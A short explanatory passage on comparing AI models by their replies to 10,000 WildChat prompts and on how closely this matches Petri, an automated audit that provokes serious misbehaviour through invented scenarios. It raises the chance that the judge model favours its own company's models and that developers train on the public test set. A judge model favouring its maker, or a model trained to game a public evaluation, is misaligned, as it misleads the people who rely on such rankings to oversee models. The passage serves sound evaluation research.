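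Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday conversations are a good guide to serious misbehaviour or because Petri's average mostly reflects everyday faults. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favoured its own company's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both could have the same bias.

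WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, since all its conversations come from people using OpenAI's models. Because it is public, developers can train on it, so it may become less useful, as SWE-bench did. Only a company with private traffic can check how well a public set predicts its own models' behaviour. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to run this check.
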